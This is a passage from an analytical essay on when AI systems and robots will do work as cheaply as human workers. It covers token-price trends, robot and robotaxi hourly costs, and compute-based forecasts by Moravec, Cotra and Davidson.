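In December 2025, Lifland added a note saying that his reasoning contained a mistake. He had asked when AI would do each task 30 times faster and 30 times more cheaply. But an agent that does 30 tasks in the time a person does one, at a thirtieth of the cost each, costs as much per hour as the person. Thirty such agents would cost as much as 30 engineers, so running that many also requires a large fall in the cost of each agent. Lifland recalculated the gap in terms of extra workers, assuming that making a worker 30 times faster is worth as much as having 30 × 30 = 900 times as many workers. Multiplying this by the 30 copies gives 27,000,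 which takes 1.9 years to reach on the token-price trend and 0.7 years on the RE-Bench trend, compared with his original 6.9 months.

The forecasts also measure the gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace. If AI has made research three times faster by then, 6.9 months of progress takes 2.3 calendar months. Lifland and Jurkovic later found that an error in their code had exaggerated this effect and made their median date for the superhuman coder too early by about nine months, which is longer than Lifland's original allowance for cost and speed.

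The model provides little information about the lag to parity itself, because even its early milestones exclude AI that can do the work but at ten times the human cost. Jurkovic's best guess was that the first systems able to do a superhuman coder's work would be 10 to 100 times too expensive to compete with an engineer. At the tenfold annual decline he cites, closing that gap would take one to two years, much longer than his median of six months. He also thought that developers might always keep running costs low, in which case the first capable system could be cheap from the start. His median may be a compromise between the two possibilities.

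Lifland revised both models in May 2025, which moved his median dates 15 to 18 months later. None of the changes he listed concerned cost and speed. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then replaced both models. Its first major milestone is an "automated coder", which can take over all of an AI company's coding. This milestone does not require 30 times as many agents or 30 times the speed, so it seems to leave no separate gap in cost and speed to estimate.

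### Long tasks

Most available values of *r* in the lag formula come from tests with short answers. Lifland noted that Epoch AI's trends mostly come from tests where the number of tokens hardly varies. Agents on long projects also fail, start again and run experiments, and the cost of this work may not fall at the same rate as token prices.

Experiments can account for most of the cost of a research task. Suppose an AI system needs $10,000 to do a task, $2,000 for tokens and $8,000 for chips to run experiments, while a person would cost $2,500. If the total cost fell tenfold a year, parity would take about seven months. If only the token cost fell that fast, and the cost of computing fell by 30% a year, parity would take more than three years. Better agents might shorten this by running fewer useless experiments.

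The cost of long tasks can fall quickly even when token prices don't change. In the earlier example of an agent with a four-hour time horizon, a correct result on a 24-hour task costs $7,680, compared with $1,680 for a person. Doubling the horizon to eight hours raises the chance of success from 1 in 64 to 1 in 8 and lowers the cost to $960. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that horizons double about every four and a half months, so on this simple model the agent would go from more than four times the human cost to well below it within half a year. The fall in cost on RE-Bench came from a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had the same token prices as the old one but needed far fewer tokens to reach the same result.

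Lifland also expects costs to fall fastest just after a first achievement. GPT-2, a model from 2019, could not have done the work of a 2025 agent with any amount of computing, so the cost of that work was once effectively infinite. Because the cost must eventually level off at some physical limit, the steepest fall should come early. The ARC-AGI-1 prices fit this pattern, as does Roodman and Bye's finding that prices fall much faster for scores that models have only just reached.

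AI may already be close to cost parity on some very long tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that, on software projects whose results are easy to check, agents available in March 2026 could complete half of those that would take a person somewhere between a month and several years. This assumes a budget for tokens and experiments about equal to the cost of a person. One piece of evidence is that Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, almost entirely by itself.

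A system that succeeds half the time at the human cost has not quite reached parity. If retrying works and every attempt uses the full budget, a correct result costs twice as much as a person, and the remaining lag is less than four months if costs fall tenfold a year. If retrying doesn't work, a person has to do the failed half. Redwood Research also expects the horizon to be much shorter at 90% reliability. The lag could be much longer for projects that are hard to check, because a person has to find the mistakes, and that person's time doesn't get cheaper.

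### Buying before parity

Some buyers will use AI while it still costs more than a person. Suppose that a fault on a shop's website costs it $10,000 an hour in lost sales. A programmer at $120 an hour would need eight hours to fix it, and would therefore cost $960. An AI system would fix it in one hour for $5,000. The AI costs more than five times as much, but it saves the shop $70,000 in sales. The shop should choose AI whenever

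AI cost − human cost < value of the time saved

The same is true when human workers are unavailable. A firm that needs 1,000 translators for a single day probably can't hire them at the usual rate, so that rate is little help in deciding whether to use AI. If nobody can do a task, there is no human cost to compare, and the buyer only has to decide whether the result is worth the price.

AI companies have an unusually strong reason not to wait for costs to fall. If costs fall tenfold a year, a company that waits a year to use an expensive coding agent saves 90% of the cost. But if the agent would have put the company several months ahead of its competitors, the delay could easily cost more than it saves. An AI company might therefore use AI for much of its research well before an ordinary software firm could justify the expense.

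## Cost parity for physical work

HLMI covers every task, so machines must also lay bricks, fold laundry and drive taxis for less than human workers cost. Cheaper tokens lower only part of the cost of this work, because the buyer must also pay for a machine, which wears out. Some definitions leave out physical work. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI only in terms of non-physical work. It also sets a looser cost condition, allowing inference to cost up to five times as much as human labor.

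For many physical tasks, the lag to cost parity hasn't begun because no robot can do them yet. Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed robots on 14 tasks for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*. Companies were using robots commercially for four of the tasks, two of them still in pilot projects. Robots could pick warehouse goods of varying weight and fragility with over 99% reliability. None could assemble IKEA furniture, cook a few simple meals or clean a whole kitchen.

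### The hourly cost of a robot

To compare a robot with a worker, an employer needs the cost of a human-hour, meaning as much work as a person does in an hour:

Robot's cost per human-hour = (purchase price ÷ working hours over its life + hourly maintenance, energy, computing and remote support) ÷ speed relative to a person

A humanoid robot made by the robotics company Figure sorted packages on a conveyor belt in an hour-long demonstration. Rivière and Denain price the Figure 03 model at $130,000 and judge that Figure's robot worked about four times slower than an average person. The table compares it with Stretch, a Boston Dynamics machine that unloads boxes in real warehouses. Rivière and Denain estimate that Stretch costs $300,000 to $500,000 and say it seems faster than people, but the table uses $400,000 and human speed.

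The five-year life and yearly maintenance at 10% of the purchase price come from Robozaps, a vendor's blog, so they may be too favourable to robots. The costs of energy, computing and remote support are invented. The support figure assumes that one employee who costs $40 an hour looks after 20 robots.

| Cost per hour of running | Figure, 20 hours a day | Figure, one 8-hour shift | Stretch, 20 hours a day |
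|---|---|---|---|
| Days worked per year | 350 | 250 | 350 |
| Purchase | $3.71 | $13.00 | $11.43 |
| Maintenance | $1.86 | $6.50 | $5.71 |
| Energy | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Computing | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Remote support | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Total | $8.17 | $22.10 | $19.74 |
| Speed relative to a person | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| **Cost per human-hour** | **$33** | **$88** | **$20** |

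Agility Robotics, another manufacturer, compares its robots with a warehouse worker who costs $30 an hour. Figure's robot would cost slightly more than that worker if it ran almost all the time, and about three times as much if it ran for a single shift. Stretch costs far more to buy but less per human-hour of work because it is faster. However, it does only one job, and an employee has to bring it to the right place.

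If computing were free, Figure's robot would still cost $31 per human-hour. Halving its purchase price and maintenance would lower the cost to about $22, and doubling its speed instead would lower it to $16. Even if it ran 20 hours a day, it would do only five human-hours of work in that time.

Mistakes add to the cost. Figure claims 95% accuracy. If a $30-an-hour worker had to redo the other 5% of the packages, that would add $1.50 per human-hour, plus the cost of finding the mistakes.

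Remote support could add much more to the cost. Maule reports in *Would you trust a humanoid robot with your household chores?* that people secretly steer some "autonomous" home robots through the difficult parts. If Figure's robot needed its own $40-an-hour operator all the time, it would cost about $185 per human-hour. The robot also wouldn't count towards HLMI, which requires machines to work unaided.

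Maule also describes a pilot project in San Francisco in which Tau Robotics rents out cleaning robots for $30 an hour. Rivière and Denain found that household robots are generally two to ten times slower than people. If that is true of Tau's robots, customers pay $60 to $300 for the cleaning a person would do in an hour. Tau's own costs may be higher than this, since it may be renting out the robots at a loss.

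### How fast robots become cheaper

Robot prices fall much more slowly than the price of a fixed AI capability. According to Fortune (2026), Bank of America expects the parts for a Chinese-made humanoid to cost less than $17,000 by 2030, down from $35,000 in 2025. Food Logistics reports a forecast that the average selling price of a humanoid will fall from about $114,700 in 2024 to $37,000 in 2030. In both forecasts, the figure falls by a factor of about 1.2 a year. At that rate, a robot that costs ten times as much as a person would take almost 13 years to reach parity. Software that starts at the same cost ratio would take one year if its cost fell tenfold annually.

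The investment bank William Blair is more optimistic. It says that a humanoid robot could cost $20,000 to $30,000 once manufacturers mass-produce it, down from about $100,000 today, and could cost less than $10 an hour to operate by the early 2030s. But if the robot still worked at a quarter of human speed, $10 an hour would mean $40 for the work a human does in an hour.

A robot's low purchase price is weak evidence of cost parity with human workers. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* gives a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030. Unitree's G1 humanoid already costs $13,500, but when a company used one to water plants, Rivière and Denain noticed that it spilled water on the floor and sometimes poured it onto the leaves.

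### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the best-documented case of a long delay between machines first doing a job and evidence that they do it as cheaply as people. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. About six years later, it is still unclear whether its rides cost less than rides with human drivers.

Robotaxis have become much cheaper. In *Robotaxis are coming to London, but will they make money?*, Lenox cites an estimate that a robotaxi cost $130,000 to $150,000 in 2021. The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* reports that the Ojai has 42% fewer sensors and costs roughly $75,000 less to produce than the Jaguar it replaces. Electrek reports a target of under $20,000 for the driving hardware.

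Some reports overstate the saving. The investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *The Robotaxi Race Just Got Serious* notes that claims of a drop in vehicle cost from over $100,000 to $20,000 seem to compare a whole Jaguar with only the driving hardware of an Ojai. The rest of the Ojai reportedly costs about $38,000 before tariffs, so the total is nearer $58,000. Most of the fleet also still consists of older models. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) counts about 300 Ojais in commercial service, while Waymo already had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026.

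Remote staff are a small expense. At any moment, about 70 people oversee those 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43 vehicles, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. If each person costs $50 an hour and all the vehicles are on the road, remote support costs about $1.17 per vehicle-hour.

The vehicle itself isn't very expensive per hour either. A $150,000 Jaguar costs $5.36 an hour if it works 16 hours a day, 350 days a year, for five years, and a $58,000 Ojai costs $2.07. Even with remote support, both cost well below a driver at, say, $20 an hour. But Waymo also has to clean, charge, repair and store its cars, and it pays for them even when they have no passengers.

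Sacra's investment research piece *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* estimates that Waymo's utilization is about 35% and Uber's is 55%. If utilization means the share of time spent carrying paying passengers, and a car costs $20 an hour in total, an hour with a passenger costs $57 at 35% utilization and $36 at 55%. Uber's drivers can also go home when demand is low, whereas Waymo's cars keep losing value.

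Fares are easier to observe than these costs. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, collected nearly 90,000 offers in San Francisco in March and April 2025. EVMagz reports that the average fare was $20.43 for Waymo, $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Waymo therefore charged 31% more than Uber and 41% more than Lyft. Its costs may have been higher, but passengers were also willing to pay extra for the novelty and for being alone in the car.

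Obi's next study (2026) found that Tesla's robotaxis charged an average of $1.99 per kilometre, less than half as much as Waymo, Uber or Lyft. But each Tesla still had a human safety driver, so Tesla was paying for a person as well as the technology, and its low fares aren't evidence that robotaxis cost less to run. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) suggests that robotaxis could eventually become the cheapest option because they need less labor and can spend more of the day in use.

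The fare for a ride with a human driver is uncertain too. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* describes tests with 174 volunteers in which Uber and Lyft charged customers very different prices for the same ride at the same time. Their fares have to cover the company's share as well as the driver's time and car.

Profits would be better evidence than fares, but Alphabet doesn't publish separate results for Waymo. Lenox writes that Waymo earns more than $350 million in annual revenue but has yet to prove that it can make sustained profits. Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) reports that companies such as Uber remain more profitable and still have a cost advantage. Sacra seems to assume that Waymo's rides already bring in more than their direct costs, but profitable rides wouldn't prove cost parity. If a ride costs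 Waymo $18 and the fare is $20, Waymo makes money, but a human driver who does the same trip for $15 is still cheaper.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give 2050 as their median year for AGI, assuming that it arrives before 2100, which they consider 80% likely. Adding physical work to the definition, or lowering the cost limit from five times the human cost to parity, could only make the date later. AI researchers gave an earlier date, 2042, for HLMI, even though it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. But the two groups answered different questions, and the institute's definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional, so the eight-year difference is weak evidence about robots.

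The panel has also forecast what share of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles will provide. One panelist works through this question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The share measures adoption rather than cost, but a very large share would be indirect evidence of cost parity, since few companies could afford to subsidise so many rides for years.

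People who work on robots disagree about how soon robots will be common. Caixin Global (2026) reports that one Chinese robotics executive expects a tipping point for humanoids by 2027, while others think it could take a decade. When the software company SoftServe surveyed its own robotics team, 44% expected home robots that can do a variety of chores to become common in five to ten years and 41% in more than ten, according to Playtech's *Ce roboți ar putea ajunge în casele românilor în următorii cinci ani*.

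The disagreement is even wider about when AI could keep itself running without people, which would require a great deal of physical work. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years, partly because the self-driving cars and delivery robots he has reported on took longer than people expected.

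### Could cheap AI research speed up robots?

If AI systems can do research cheaply, robots might improve much faster than they have in the past. Better control software could make existing robots faster and more reliable, which would lower their cost per human-hour of work without changing the hardware. If Figure's robot reached human speed, that cost would drop from $33 to about $8. A developer could send the new software to every robot already in use, so some physical tasks might reach cost parity very suddenly.

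Some evidence suggests that robot software can improve quickly. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoids, such as using a key and hanging up a dress shirt, and expected them to take years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. The company says its robots needed less than nine hours of practice data for most of the tasks. But Rivière and Denain put the robots' average success rate at around 52%. The robot that opened a door with a key was about five times slower than a person and hadn't been shown to open other doors.

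Results are worse on less selective tests. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* reports that the best team on a benchmark of 1,000 realistic household activities fully completed 12.4% of the tasks. When Anthropic tested whether general AI models could control robots, models that had to handle objects using low-level controls completed the full task at most 5.5% of the time. They did better with software already trained to move a robot arm.

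More AI researchers wouldn't necessarily remove the main obstacle. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says that future progress depends partly on high-quality training data. Language models learned from existing text, but much of the data on handling objects has to be collected, often with real robots. Simulation can replace some of this work. *Forrester predicts cautious surge in humanoid robots* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a report that mentions an Nvidia tool for cutting the development of a robot model from three months to 36 hours. That figure is Nvidia's own claim, and it concerns development time rather than the cost of finished work.

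The evidence is weaker for robot manufacturing. William Blair estimates that joints and their motors account for more than half the cost of building a humanoid, and AI research would have to make these parts cheaper too. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that robots are physical objects, so a company can't copy them as it can software. The roboticist Brooks argues that making a technology work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying its first few dozen customers.

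Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 1.2 million humanoids in 2030. If each does five human-hours of work a day, 350 days a year, it does about as much as one full-time employee. Replacing the 7 million US workers in the category covered by Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* would then take almost six years of production at the 2030 rate, even if no robot went to any other job. While robots were scarce, their owners could also charge nearly as much as the workers they replaced, so employers would save little.

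## Running costs in forecasts based on computing power

Several well-known forecasts of human-level AI are based on estimates of how much computing power a system would need to do a person's work and when somebody could afford it. Some give the date when people could afford to run such a system, while others give the date when a developer could afford to train it. A cost-parity clause makes either date later only if the system still costs more to run than a human worker when it first works.

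### From computing power to dollars per hour

Runtime compute is the computing power needed to run an AI system at the working speed of one human. To turn it into an hourly cost, a forecaster needs to know how fast a chip is and what it costs to rent. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at most. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that an H100 achieves 40% of its maximum speed, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and rents for $2.50 an hour. Then

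Cost per human-hour = (runtime compute ÷ usable speed of one chip) × hourly rent

A system that needs 10^15 FLOP per second uses 2.5 chips and costs $6.25 an hour. The table compares this and other costs with the US average of $54 an hour for a full-time private-sector worker. Its figures are based on the price of computing falling by 30% a year.

| Runtime compute (FLOP per second) | Chips | Cost per human-hour | Years until it costs $54 |
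|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 0.25 | $0.63 | Already cheaper |
| 10^15 | 2.5 | $6.25 | Already cheaper |
| 10^16 | 25 | $62.50 | 0.4 |
| 10^17 | 250 | $625 | 6.9 |
| 10^18 | 2,500 | $6,250 | 13.3 |

If a system still costs more than human workers, needing ten times as much computing delays cost parity by about 6.5 years when cheaper chips are the only source of savings. If better software also reduces the computing needed for the same work, and the total cost falls fivefold a year, the delay is 1.4 years.

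Utilisation, the share of their maximum speed that the chips achieve, affects costs as much as rent does. If it were 20% instead of 40%, every cost in the table would double. The speed of the work matters less, because a system that works twice as fast on twice as many chips costs the same per human-hour of work. The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts and checking.

### Estimates based on the brain

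In 1998 nobody could measure what a human-level AI system would need, so the roboticist Hans Moravec used the human brain as a guide. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that hardware with enough processing power and memory would be available "in cheap machines in the 2020s". His forecast includes a cost condition, but he didn't define "cheap" relative to human wages.

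In a book chapter from the same period, Moravec explains how he estimated the brain's computing power:

1. The retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. Robot vision programs need about 100 computer instructions for each such detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
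4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

The fourth step is the weakest because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing for its size as the retina does.

The best supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. If one cost $20 million and did 3 million MIPS, enough of them to match the brain would have cost about $670 million, or roughly $15,000 an hour over five years of constant use. Moravec thought that nobody would use such expensive machines to imitate one person when millions of people were available for far less, so AI research would have to wait for cheaper computing. On this view, high prices delay the first human-level AI, as well as the point at which it costs no more than a human worker, because researchers need affordable machines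 to develop the software.

AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) uses a relationship observed in real computers to convert Moravec's estimate for the brain, 100 million MIPS, into about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second. Grace found that an hour on such hardware already cost about 30 times less than a person who charged $100 an hour. Using a trend in which prices fell tenfold every four years, she calculated that the two had cost the same in about 2009. If the brain needed ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, the date would have been about 2013.

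At $2.50 an hour for an H100, the same computing power costs about 19 cents an hour. Machines still cannot do most freelance projects to a client's satisfaction, so cheap hardware was not enough. Grace made this point in 2015, writing that if the estimates were right and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". Her calculation doesn't show whether Moravec's figure was much too low or missing software was the main obstacle.

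Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, examined the first possibility. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the brain's computing power. According to a summary by Open Philanthropy, which published the report, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to do tasks as well as the brain. That is about 33 times Moravec's figure.

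A simple calculation illustrates how uncertain such estimates are. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections that pass signals between cells. Each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second, or 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second in total. If a computer can imitate each signal with a single FLOP, the example chips could do the brain's work for between 6 cents and $12.50 an hour. If each signal takes 100 FLOP, the cost is $6.25 to $1,250 an hour.

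Carlsmith estimates only how much computing power would be enough, so his figure includes no date or cost condition. Using it to estimate when machines will cost no more than human workers requires adding hardware prices and a wage. At 10^15 FLOP per second, the hardware is already much cheaper than an average worker. If the figure is ten times too low, the hardware costs slightly more than the worker and reaches parity within months.

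An estimate based on the brain also doesn't account for how efficient AI software is. The computing that software needs for a given task has fallen greatly since 1998, while the amount the brain does has stayed the same. The first human-level system could therefore need far more computing than the estimate, and a later one far less.

### When training sets the date

Ajeya Cotra dealt with this problem by adding a margin to her estimate of the brain's computing power. Her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy, forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second, and she assumes that a transformative model would need about 10^16. The extra factor of ten reflects her judgement of how sophisticated AI designs were in 2020.

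Cotra calls this figure FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. Her main interest, however, is in what it would cost to train the model, and the runtime figure is one of the inputs:

Training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per training example × number of training examples

The length of a training example, which Cotra calls the effective horizon, is how long the model must work before it learns whether it did well. This might be a second for predicting the next word, or years for running a company. She considers anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and calls this her biggest source of uncertainty. The number of examples grows with the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. She estimates about 3 × 10^14 parameters,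 slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The median estimate for training compute ranges from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon.

Cotra's forecast explicitly considers affordability, but of training. One of its spreadsheets is titled "When required computation may be affordable", where the computation is the training run. The forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the report.

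Would a cost-parity clause have made these dates later? Probably not, as one can see by comparing the two uses of computing. At 10^16 FLOP per second, a training run of 10^31 FLOP uses as much computing as running the finished model for 10^15 seconds, or about 32 million years. If a developer spent $200 billion on the training run, running the model for one human-hour would cost

$200 billion × (3.6 × 10^19 FLOP ÷ 10^31 FLOP) = $0.72

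At the low end of her estimates, the training run would have to cost about $15 trillion before the model cost as much to run as an average worker. With a training run of 10^36 FLOP at the same total price, an hour of running the model would cost even less, under a thousandth of a cent. Within this framework, any model that someone can afford to train costs far less to run than an average worker from the day it is finished.

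A higher runtime figure would nevertheless delay the forecast. If the model needs ten times as much computing per second, it probably also has ten times as many parameters and needs up to ten times as much data, so training takes up to 100 times as much computing. Cotra assumed that hardware performance per dollar and software efficiency would each double every 2.5 years, and that spending on training would grow by only 3% a year after reaching about $200 billion. At those rates, a hundredfold increase in training computing takes almost eight years. If software efficiency doubled every year instead, the increase would take less than five years.

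Her overall median would move by less than this because some of her hypotheses don't use the runtime figure. One of these estimates training compute from all the computing done by evolution.

According to Epoch AI, the approach treats computing power as a key bottleneck to AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom but says a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Most dates now discussed range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

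### What AI can "readily" do

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He asks how long it will take to go from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can readily do all of them. Cognitive tasks are whatever people could do remotely or with their brains, so they include a plumber's planning but not the physical part of the job.

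Davidson says that AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from making the engineering and workflow changes needed to use it, and could make those changes within a year if they prioritised them. In his terms, AI could readily *perform* every task even if only one copy of it exists, but to readily *automate* every task there must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does them.

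The first condition is about cost but differs from cost parity. Suppose AI does a task for $40 an hour and a worker costs $54. AI has reached parity on running costs, but a firm that needs only 100 hours of the work saves $1,400. If changing its workflow costs $10,000, the change isn't profitable, so AI can't readily do the task for that firm. Conversely, a system that costs $60 an hour might still be profitable if it finishes the work overnight.

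The condition hardly affects Davidson's dates. He says in a footnote that, according to the model, AI will do the tasks more cheaply than humans. In another, he says that automation requires enough computing "to cheaply replace the humans currently doing the task", but that this is rarely a bottleneck. Requiring enough copies of the AI to do everyone's work, instead of just one copy, usually delays the date by less than a year.

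His best guesses are that training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods, and that running it would take 10^16 FLOP per second. Together with other assumptions, these guesses imply that when the first such AI is trained, there would be enough computing power to run about 10 trillion copies. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power but the training requirement stayed the same, there would still be enough for a trillion copies, more than 100 for every person alive, and the forecast date would barely change.

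If the training requirement also rose a hundredfold, as in Cotra's approach, the delay would be longer. Davidson gives dates of 2038, 2044 and 2050 for training requirements of about 10^33, 10^36 and 10^39 FLOP. Each thousandfold increase therefore adds six years, so a hundredfold increase would add about four. These estimates are rough because he also varied the distance between 20% and full automation across the three cases.

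The delay is shorter than in Cotra's forecast mainly because, in Davidson's model, AI speeds up its own development. Before AI can do everything, it helps design chips and write software, and it makes the world richer, so there is more money for bigger training runs. His median date for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks is 2043. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the documentation for an online version of his model, gives 2045. He assumes no delay between developing AI and using it, so people would lose their jobs to AI later than either date.

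*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, gives running costs a more direct role. It simulates how the world divides its effective compute (computing power adjusted for software quality) between training and inference. More training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more inference lets it do more work on the tasks it can already do. The model also simulates how investors divide their money between computing hardware, software research and other capital.

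If AI needed ten times as much computing to run, the same amount of inference computing would produce a tenth of the work. The economy in the model could shift computing from training to inference, but later tasks would then take longer to automate. The size of the delay depends on the scenario. *GATE* is designed to let users compare many scenarios, and its main outputs are quantities such as the share of tasks automated each year. To find a date for cost parity, a user would have to compare the cost of inference with wages at each point in the simulation.

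### Trading training for running

A developer can often get the same performance from a smaller training run by using more computing power each time the model runs. The model might write out more reasoning, or produce many answers and submit the best one. Davidson mentions that OpenAI had a model generate 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and picked the best. This improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger.

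Using a smaller training run and more computation per task allows human-level AI to be achieved earlier, but makes it more expensive to run. Suppose a large model could do an hour of human work for $5, and a developer could get the same quality from a training run a tenth of the size by having the model generate 100 times as many tokens. The smaller run produces a model with about a third as many parameters, so each token costs about a third as much. An hour of human work then costs roughly $158, almost three times the cost of an average worker.

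Davidson's simple calculation has the largest training run growing about tenfold every two years. On that trend, the smaller model arrives two years before the large one. The two kinds of definition then give different results:

- With no cost condition, the milestone arrives two years earlier.
- With a cost-parity clause, the cost first has to fall from $158 to $54. If it falls fivefold a year, this takes about eight months, so the milestone arrives 16 months earlier.
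- If only hardware gets cheaper, by 30% a year, the fall takes three years. The large model reaches the milestone first, and the trade makes no difference to the date.

Davidson estimates that using more computing to run a system could reduce the training run it needs by a factor of 10 to 1,000, possibly more. Including this trade in his model makes his best-guess date for full automation about five years earlier. In one of his examples, a developer's training run is 100 times too small, but the developer has enough computing to run 100 billion full-sized systems. Making up for the smaller training run reduces the output to that of 1 billion such systems, so each unit of work takes 100 times as much computing.

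Such waste is acceptable in his model because the world has far more runtime compute than it needs. The trade is much less attractive if computing is scarce, and it is worthwhile only where somebody can recognise the best answer with little effort.

### What reasoning models change

Since late 2024, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 have made this trade routine. For example, the o3 preview's expensive run on ARC-AGI-1 started at 912 times the human cost. Such a large initial gap is to be expected when a developer uses extra thinking to reach a result early.

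Reasoning models also make it harder to estimate how much computing an AI system needs per second of human work. Cotra assumed that a transformative model working at human speed would run through its network 0.1 to 10 times a second, roughly the rate at which people speak, read and react. For a language model, each run reads or produces about one token. If a reasoning model used a million tokens to do an hour of human work, it would run through its network about 278 times for every second the person would have worked, far above Cotra's range.

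The total is less surprising, because the network is so much smaller than the one she imagined. Each token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so

278 tokens per second × 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token ≈ 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second

This is about half of Carlsmith's estimate for the brain and costs $3.47 an hour on the example chips. A harder job that needed 30 times as many tokens per human-hour would cost about $104 an hour, which would be too expensive. A single runtime figure for "one human" therefore leaves out large differences between tasks.

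The earlier conclusion that a newly trained model would cost far less to run than a human worker is also less certain. It depended on training using vastly more computing power than running the model for an hour. If a developer stops training early and has the model think 1,000 times longer, an hour of work that would have cost $0.72 could cost hundreds of dollars. Forecasts based on training alone may therefore date the first achievement too late and underestimate how long cost parity takes to follow.

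This problem affects Davidson's forecast less, because he included the tradeoff between training and runtime compute more than a year before o1 appeared. But he also assumed that runtime compute would be plentiful. Heavy use of reasoning and the shortage of AI chips in 2026 both make that assumption harder to defend.

The extra cost may not last, because distillation can produce a smaller model that reaches the same answers with shorter reasoning. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into running the model on problems, which uses chips in much the same way as serving customers. Making models cheaper to run therefore makes some kinds of training cheaper too, so training and running are less separate than the early forecasts assumed.

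### How many copies a developer can run

Once training is over, the developer can use the same chips to run the model. The number of copies they can run at once is

Copies = training compute ÷ (length of training in seconds × runtime compute of one copy)

Davidson's figure of 10 trillion copies follows from his requirements of 10^36 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP per second to run each copy, if the training run lasts about four months, or 10^7 seconds. Both requirements assume 2020 software. Better software would reduce them, but the number of copies would stay the same only if it reduced both by the same factor.

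The same calculation gives a much smaller number for a model closer to today's. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens in 10^7 seconds.

1. Running the model takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. Training takes about three times as much, because the developer's chips also have to work out how to adjust each parameter.
2. Training therefore takes 3 × 2 × 10^12 × 20 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. At 4 × 10^14 usable FLOP per second, this requires 30,000 chips.
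3. After training, those chips can process 6 million tokens a second.
4. If each copy works at 10 tokens a second, they can run 600,000 copies at once.

At $2.50 per chip per hour, the chips cost $75,000 an hour, or 12.5 cents for each copy. If the developer had used the brain-based runtime figure of 10^16 FLOP per second, which is 500 times the figure based on tokens, the same chips would have run only 1,200 copies, at $62.50 an hour each.

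The number of copies of a model that its training chips can run also grows more slowly than training compute. If developers increase data in proportion to the number of parameters, a model ten times larger takes 100 times as much computing to train. Training it in the same time takes 100 times as many chips, but each copy takes ten times as much computing to run, so those chips can run only ten times as many copies. Developers who train a small model on unusually large amounts of text can run more copies for the same training compute.

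There are several reasons to doubt that 600,000 copies would mean 600,000 workers.

Ten tokens a second is only 36,000 tokens an hour. If an hour of human work takes a million tokens, as in the reasoning-model example, the chips could do the work of 21,600 people. That would still be a very large workforce for one company, and the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost $3.47.

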